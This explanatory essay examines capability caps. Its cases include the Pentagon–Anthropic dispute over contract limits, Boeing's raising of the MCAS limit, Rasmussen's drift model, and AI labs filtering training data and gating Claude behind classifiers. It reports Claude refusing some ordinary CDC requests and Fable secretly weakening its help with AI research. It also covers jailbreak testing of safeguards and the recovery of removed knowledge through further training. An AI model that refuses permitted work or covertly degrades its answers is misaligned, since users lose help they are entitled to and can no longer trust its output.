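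On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters that would promote drones and robots across all the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a full command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

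The command would not itself change any limit on target selection, but its mission is to field large numbers of cheap drones, and human approval of their targets would take many operators. If an operator needs 30 seconds to consider each target, 1,000 drones that each find one target an hour would keep more than eight operators busy without a break. The military would have to train more operators, let them approve groups of targets, or let the drones decide.

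### A limit in a supplier's contract

Suppliers can also restrict how a military uses their products. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is the most prominent test of such a restriction.

The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats most of them as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

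These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. They restricted how the Pentagon could use Claude without reducing what Claude was able to do. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. The restriction was a cap on autonomy rather than just a shortfall in ability, because the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself what Claude was good enough to do and Anthropic withheld permission for safety reasons. The ban on surveillance was partly for safety, since Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but the company also objected to mass surveillance as a violation of Americans' rights.

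### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Over the following months of emails and draft contracts, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from sensitive military work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

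Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude. It then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law had its own route for appeals.

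More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the Pentagon's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, so keeping the two prohibitions could cost it far more than the original $200 million contract was worth.

### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

The Pentagon had serious reasons for objecting to such terms. An elected government is accountable for how its military fights, and courts and Congress can restrain it, but software suppliers are not elected. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander using ten AI products might have to follow ten different policies during an operation. Hegseth described Anthropic's aim as "veto power" over military decisions.

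A more practical concern is that software might refuse or fail when soldiers depend on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions. That would be unworkable against an incoming missile. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

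In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a similar delay in combat could be fatal. These refusals came from restrictions in the model's behaviour, however, while the two disputed prohibitions existed only in the contract.

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like ordinary hardware. They said Anthropic could therefore train its preferences into a future version without the Pentagon noticing. Anthropic replied that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version first.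 This reply addresses the fear of a remote off switch more fully than the concern about future versions, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. But the government conceded that this risk applies to any opaque AI model, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

Thayer (2026) makes the general objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it does not by itself justify forbidding military contractors to use Claude for unrelated work.

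### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law (order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges there gave more weight to the military's needs during a war than to one company's financial losses.

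On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The law at issue covered the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She noted that a day after making the designation, the Pentagon had emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a contract. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, violating the company's right to free speech.

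The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, this law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions were irrelevant. It accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch, but noted that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever.

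Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, also stressed the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

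Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage and should not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. I think this is the ruling's most important consequence for capability caps. If it stands, a supplier that openly limits the military use of its product may face a penalty intended for saboteurs, which gives it a strong reason not to set limits.

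Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also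 expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

The Pentagon moved to replace Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, said it had reached its own agreement with the department. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a message to staff as "safety theater". As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic had kept its two prohibitions, but they could restrict the military only while it was a customer.

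## Why some limits hold and others are raised

When a machine starts doing something that its original limit ruled out, one of three things may have happened:

- A cap is raised on evidence when the people responsible for it loosen it after showing that the system is still acceptably safe at the new level.
- A cap erodes when somebody loosens it without showing this. The change can still be official, with a meeting and a signature.
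- A cap is bypassed when it stays in force on paper but no longer prevents the harm its designers had in mind.

A cap can be raised on evidence, eroded without it, or bypassed. These outcomes are easy to confuse because the machine ends up less restricted in all three. To tell a raised cap from an eroded one, an outsider has to find out what evidence existed before the change. A good safety record afterwards does not show that the change was justified, since a careless change can turn out well. Detecting a bypass requires looking at how people use the machine, because a robot arm fitted with a blade can cut someone and still stay within its force limit.

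The evidence also has to be about safety. Proof that a machine needs more power to do its job is a reason to want a higher limit, but it does not show what happens if the more powerful machine fails. When Boeing changed flight-control software on the 737 MAX, it had evidence that the software needed more power to do its job, but too little evidence of what would happen if it failed.

### The first version of MCAS

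The 737 MAX was an update of a 1967 airliner. Its larger new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

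MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed, and only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high. It could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes these limits.

Boeing's 0.6-degree limit only partly fits the definition of a capability cap. Boeing could have allowed more movement and it recorded the limit, but it probably chose that figure mainly because high-speed manoeuvres needed no more. The low limit still made a malfunction much less dangerous.

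Boeing had already built a more restricted MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. The tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. The airliner's version had none of these restrictions.

### The increase to 2.5 degrees

During flight tests, Boeing's pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. Regulators from nine countries and the European Union later reviewed the aircraft's certification, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) confirms that "unacceptable stall characteristics" drove the change.

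The increase was so large because the force that air exerts on a tail is proportional to the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, the stabiliser must tilt roughly four times as far to produce the same force, which is about the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The increase therefore began as an attempt to meet a safety rule, not to save money. Commercial pressure had more influence on how Boeing presented MCAS. The company wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

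Two senior Boeing managers approved the redesign of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House investigators could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

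### What the higher limit demanded of pilots

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Under the old limit, a false activation would have stopped after 2.2 seconds, even if the pilot did nothing. Under the new limit, it could continue for 9.3 seconds.

| Pilot's reaction time | Movement under the 0.6-degree limit | Movement under the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
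| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The old limit had protected even pilots who reacted slowly, but the new one depended on a quick response from pilots whose manual no longer mentioned MCAS.

Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this test in internal documents from 2015 onwards but never gave the result to the FAA.

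The limit also applied to each activation, not to the total. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle reading stayed high, MCAS would start again five seconds later. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations.

A single faulty sensor could start this sequence because MCAS read only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. The g-force condition might have blocked a false activation, but the delivered version of MCAS did not include it.

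Boeing's engineers noticed both weaknesses. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly countered a test pilot's inputs, another engineer wrote that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety problem. Boeing later told the House committee that its experts had considered repeated activation and expected crews to manage it with familiar techniques.

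### The analysis that Boeing did not fully redo

Boeing had classed a false activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A more serious rating could have required a second sensor.

Accounts differ on how much of this analysis Boeing repeated after the redesign. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the company failed to re-run safety assessments on the updated software. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, says in a footnote that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a moving simulator after the change and left its rating unchanged. But the investigation of the first crash found that the simulated failures had reached only 0.6 degrees.

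As the NTSB explains, Boeing's tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that could cause it. A false angle reading would also set off a stall warning and make the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing therefore measured how pilots responded to one problem, when a real failure would give them several at once.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. Some of the final flight tests in late 2016 still used the older, weaker software, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

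### The crashes and the inquiries

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric control of the stabiliser and landed safely. But they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, and the NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed.

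Not everyone at the FAA knew about the redesign. According to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, covered by Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the wider operating range, but Boeing had not pointed out the changes to the certification engineers. At a technical briefing in 2012, MCAS had taken up two lines of text in 482 slides. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed regulators of the expanded range many times. Both accounts can be true, because telling some officials did not ensure that the right engineers reassessed the risk.

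A later audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the process could still fail because the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. The company that wanted the change therefore had great influence over whether anyone else would examine it. Two of the audit's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rule for modifying older aircraft models.

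In its review of the repaired aircraft, the FAA (2022) treats the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues. Boeing's new software compares two sensors and cannot activate repeatedly. Restoring the 0.6-degree limit alone would not have fixed the reliance on a single sensor or the repeated commands.

Boeing eroded a safety limit when it made the MAX's flight-control software stronger. It had good evidence that the plane needed more help near a stall, but it had not shown that the stronger software would be safe with a faulty sensor.

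### Rasmussen's model of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offers a general explanation of how organisations come to work close to danger. He describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company loses too much money beyond the first, the staff have too much work beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

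Rules never specify every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations. Managers push them towards cheaper methods, and they prefer methods that take less effort. Both pressures move work away from the financial and workload boundaries and towards the boundary of safe operation. Nobody has to decide to take a risk, because each small change looks like an ordinary improvement.

Backup protections can hide this movement, because weakening one of several defences usually has no visible effect and nobody learns that the margin has shrunk. How much one department can safely change then depends on what other departments have already done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns had each made changes that suited their own work, and together these changes made the accident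 possible.

Safety campaigns can push in the opposite direction, but only while someone keeps them going. Wider safety margins may not last either, since people adapt to them and use up the extra room. Rasmussen preferred making the real boundary visible and letting people practise working near it. For capability caps, this implies that a limit far below the dangerous level may be easier to erode than one close to it, because users learn that exceeding the lower limit usually does no harm.

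The model explains part of the MCAS case well. Boeing accepted a single sensor partly because the hazard rating was low. The rating was low because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly, but the company had information about MCAS removed from pilots' materials. Each decision relied on a defence that another weakened. However, the model describes a gradual drift towards cheaper or easier work, whereas the increase to 2.5 degrees was a single, approved step prompted by a handling problem.

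### What would count against the model

The model is hard to test after an accident because one can explain either outcome with it, blaming cost pressure if a cap fails and crediting some opposing pressure if it holds. To test it, researchers would have to measure both pressures before they knew whether the cap held.

Researchers could test the model by, for example, following several companies that use the same hazardous process and recording how close each operates to a known safety boundary. The model predicts that safety margins will shrink fastest where cost and workload pressures are strong and safety efforts are weak. It would count against the model if margins stayed the same in those companies, or shrank just as fast in companies under little pressure.

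Rasmussen relies largely on investigations of accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, which cannot show how many organisations faced similar pressure and kept their safety margins. Chernobyl also fits poorly with his claim that a "competitive environment" causes the drift, since a Soviet power station had no commercial rivals. Production targets might have had the same effect, but then the model would be about pressure to produce in general rather than competition.

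### Eight cases compared

The table compares MCAS with the main caps from robotics, transport, medicine and weapons.

| Case | Motive | Specification | Enforcement layer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots working beside people | Keep collisions below the pain threshold | Force and pressure limits for each body region | Mostly control software | Held since 2016 |
| DJI drones | Keep careless pilots out of restricted airspace | Zones on a map | Software | Eroded when warnings replaced blocking |
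| Automated cars | Avoid situations the car might misjudge | 60 km/h on divided roads | Law, applied when authorities approve a car | Raised to 130 km/h with little road evidence |
| OpenAPS insulin pumps | Keep an overdose correctable | Maximum rate and insulin on board | Software, with a separate limit in the pump | Raised in stages by each user |
| Locked medical algorithms | Keep the tested version in use | No changes outside an authorised plan | Regulator's rule | Held, with approved updates |
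| Sedasys | Have help ready if sedation goes too deep | An anaesthesia professional on site | Regulator's rule and contract | Held until the maker withdrew the machine |
| US autonomous weapons | Avoid unintended attacks | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Internal order | In force, but open to bypass through broad target groups |
| MCAS | Restrict how far software can move the tail | 0.6 degrees per activation | Software | Eroded when Boeing raised it to 2.5 degrees |

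These eight cases are a small, non-random sample. All have public records, often because people argued about them, and MCAS is famous only because two aircraft crashed. Caps that worked for decades without attracting attention are probably missing. Some of the outcomes are also debatable, particularly whether regulators had enough evidence to raise the speed limit for cars.

The eight cases are too few to show which explanation matters most, because four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways. They can still reveal obvious exceptions to an explanation.

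### Law or a company's choice

Caps might last longer when the law requires them. DJI's no-fly zones for its drones fit this explanation, because they were voluntary and the company could drop them.

The robots and the cars are exceptions to the pattern that voluntary limits are raised and legal limits hold. The robots' force limits are voluntary but have not changed since 2016, perhaps because companies can use fences instead. The law slowed the increase in the cars' speed limit from 60 km/h but did not prevent it.

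### Measurable units

A limit stated as a number should be easier to defend than one stated in a vague phrase, because anyone can see when the number changes. The robots' force limits, which are stated in newtons, fit this explanation.

MCAS is the clearest example of a measurable limit that did not hold. Boeing specified the limit to a tenth of a degree, then quadrupled it. Measurable units help only if the people who would object to an increase are told about it, and the FAA's certification engineers did not learn of this one in time.

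The weapons directive has the opposite problem. Its phrase about human judgment has survived since 2012, but is so vague that its survival is weak evidence that armed forces have kept to it.

### A requirement for new evidence

The case of Sedasys fits the idea that a cap holds when nobody may lift it without new evidence. The on-site requirement stayed because Ethicon never met the FDA's conditions for lifting it. But if the evidence is too expensive to collect, a cap can stay in place after it stops being useful.

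MCAS does not fit this explanation on paper, because aviation rules required a safety assessment. But Boeing had a large say in how much new analysis its change needed, whereas the FDA set the test for Sedasys and would have judged the results. A requirement for evidence therefore seems to protect a cap much better when the party that wants to lift the cap cannot decide whether the requirement applies. This is the most promising of the four explanations, but it rests on very few cases.

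### Who benefits and who gets hurt

People may be quicker to remove a limit if others will suffer the consequences. DJI fits this pattern, because ending its manual reviews saved staff costs, while a stray drone mainly endangers people in other aircraft. Boeing fits less well, because although passengers and crews died, the company also suffered when aviation authorities grounded its best-selling aircraft worldwide. The grounding could have restrained Boeing only if its managers expected it when they approved the change.

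Insulin pump users are an exception, since the person who gains from a higher dose limit is also the person an overdose would harm. They still raise their limits, because high glucose harms them too. Many may accept a slow, staged increase because they bear the risk themselves, but the software also makes them wait, so it is unclear whether they would do so by choice.

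## Limits AI labs place on their own models

Companies that build general-purpose AI models have begun to limit them, mostly because of how other people might use them. A company can keep an ability out of a model, block that ability's use, restrict what the model does on its own, or hold off on building or releasing a more capable one.

The choice between removing an ability and blocking its use depends largely on who has the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check every request. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, modify it and run it without those checks, and the company cannot recall the copies. A limit on such an "open-weight" model therefore has to be built into the model.

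### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before publishing the weights in November 2026. It announced the limits in October as fears grew that AI could accelerate hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

The company had reason not to rely on training the model to refuse. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when British and American government institutes tested the previous model, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack software. K3 was weaker than its American rivals, though. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

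Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the newer model's hacking skill grew as Moonshot trained it further, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security material in the general data it used midway through training, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

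It then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
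|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). It looks more effective when measured by failures, since the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also makes the loss of skill look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, though a real attacker can usually try more than once.

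The cap has not obviously weakened the model's general coding ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring the cap's effect properly would require the same score for the version trained with the security material.

Moonshot set the level by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It did not want an open-weight model to be better at hacking than every existing model, and it says that closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also argues, Maier reports, that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

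Moonshot's limit rises whenever the closed models improve, whereas the force limit on a factory robot stays the same when another company builds a stronger robot. This makes some sense, because weakening one model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable one. However, such a limit doesn't indicate how much hacking ability would be safe to release.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

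Researchers have removed dangerous biological knowledge more thoroughly from much smaller models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version dropped every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final one. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share dropped there to about 5%. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

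A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without having this knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no decline in the models' unrelated knowledge.

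More importantly, the filtered models resisted tampering through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing biology. Earlier methods suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, and a few hundred steps of further training can usually bring it back. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the best of these older methods, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

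O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since anyone equipped to run 100 could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, because the benchmark they used and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also offers less protection when an agent can search the web, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

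Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models on the filtered and unfiltered data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points), though a margin that small means the model had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The researchers found no significant loss in other subjects. They left resistance to tampering for later work.

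Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering can be made more precise and harder to undo. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, which kept more of the harmless text around them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did only slightly worse at biology. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model trained on document-filtered data did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computation.

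*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that pushed a model away from medical knowledge. At one billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to the models people use, which can be much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models and 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but the larger models also needed less new medical text to recover, relative to the computation used to train them.

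AI companies publish little about what they remove from their models' training data. OpenAI has written that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could afford this kind of research but were "incredibly secretive" about their training.

### Why general skill fills the gaps

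Moonshot's filter left most of the hacking ability in place, while filtered biology models fell to chance on some tests. One likely reason is that hacking depends less on rare facts. A fact about a particular virus appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them has little else to infer it from. Finding a flaw in a program mostly takes skills that any good programmer needs, such as following how data moves through the code and testing a guess about why it fails. Customers want these skills, so Moonshot kept the coding tasks that teach them.

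A model can also learn about a subject from short passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that looks for whole documents about a subject will miss these passages.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge but fails on tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Hacking seems to fall in between, since it needs some specialist knowledge and a lot of general skill.

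*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues mathematically that removing every harmful document from the training data makes a model independent of those documents but does not determine how easily it will learn the subject later, because the safe documents may already have taught it most of what it needs.

The same work reports an experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Two models can behave identically but have different numerical weights, and further training may go faster from one set of weights than from the other. The researchers changed which model recovered the knowledge faster by rearranging some of the weights, without removing any more data. The result applies to particular training runs and doesn't change the models' low scores before tampering. But slow relearning is weaker evidence than it seemed that a model is far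 from having the ability.

Filtering training data is therefore closer than refusal training to fitting a machine with a weak motor. The comparison is imperfect because better general reasoning may help a model work out what its training data left out, whereas improving the rest of a machine does not make its motor stronger.

### One model, two releases

Anthropic kept its model's dangerous abilities and blocked most people from using them. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI classifiers check for certain kinds of request, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. According to Anthropic, they cover three areas:

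- In cybersecurity, they cover attacks on software and offensive hacking more broadly.
- In biology and chemistry, they initially covered most requests, because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough.
- They also cover distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic's concern was that somebody could copy Fable's abilities into a model without safeguards.

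Anthropic measured the cyber limit by giving Fable hacking tasks and having the classifiers block responses outright. Fable made no progress on the tasks, though this test involved no attempt to evade the safeguards. In a separate programme, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks ruling out such methods is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

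Fable's users lost little on average. The fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the user always received a notice. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that even with the fallback on, Fable scored four points above Opus 4.8, the next-best model, on a broad index of AI ability.

The fallback rate varies widely between users. If 3% of all sessions concerned biology or chemistry and nearly all of them triggered the fallback, the overall rate could stay below 5% while biologists almost never got the model everyone else was using. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable sooner.

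Biologists had a lot to lose from the limits on biology. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of the company's drug design work about tenfold, and that its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of its weaker models about 80% of the time. The company planned to give selected researchers a version without these limits. As with DJI's unlocking of restricted zones, a private company would decide who qualified for an exception.

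Business customers also gave up some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all their traffic with models of this class for 30 days to help it spot misuse spread over many requests. It promised not to train new models on the data.

This cap is software in front of a capable model, so it works only while Anthropic controls the weights. Its advantage over filtering is that the company can narrow a classifier within weeks, or lift it for one laboratory, without training a new model.

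### The limit that users could not see

At launch, Anthropic also made Fable's answers less effective if a user asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing the infrastructure for a large training run. It did not tell users when this happened. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the system card, a technical document published with the model, and listed methods such as altering the prompt and steering the model's internal processing.

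Developers were furious. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade a model's help with research without telling the user. Robert Scoble, a technology blogger, said he had never seen the AI community so angry about a major release. Within about two days, Anthropic dropped the hidden weakening and handled these requests as it already handled those about biology and hacking. Fable would refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model, and the user would be told.

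One argument for hiding a limit is that a visible fallback shows people where the boundary lies, so a company may have to draw it more broadly and inconvenience more of them. Anthropic said that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom its terms of service are little use. But a hidden limit can reduce trust even among people it never affects. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened it, and may stop trusting good answers too. Outsiders also can't check whether a system stays within a limit when nothing shows that the limit is operating.

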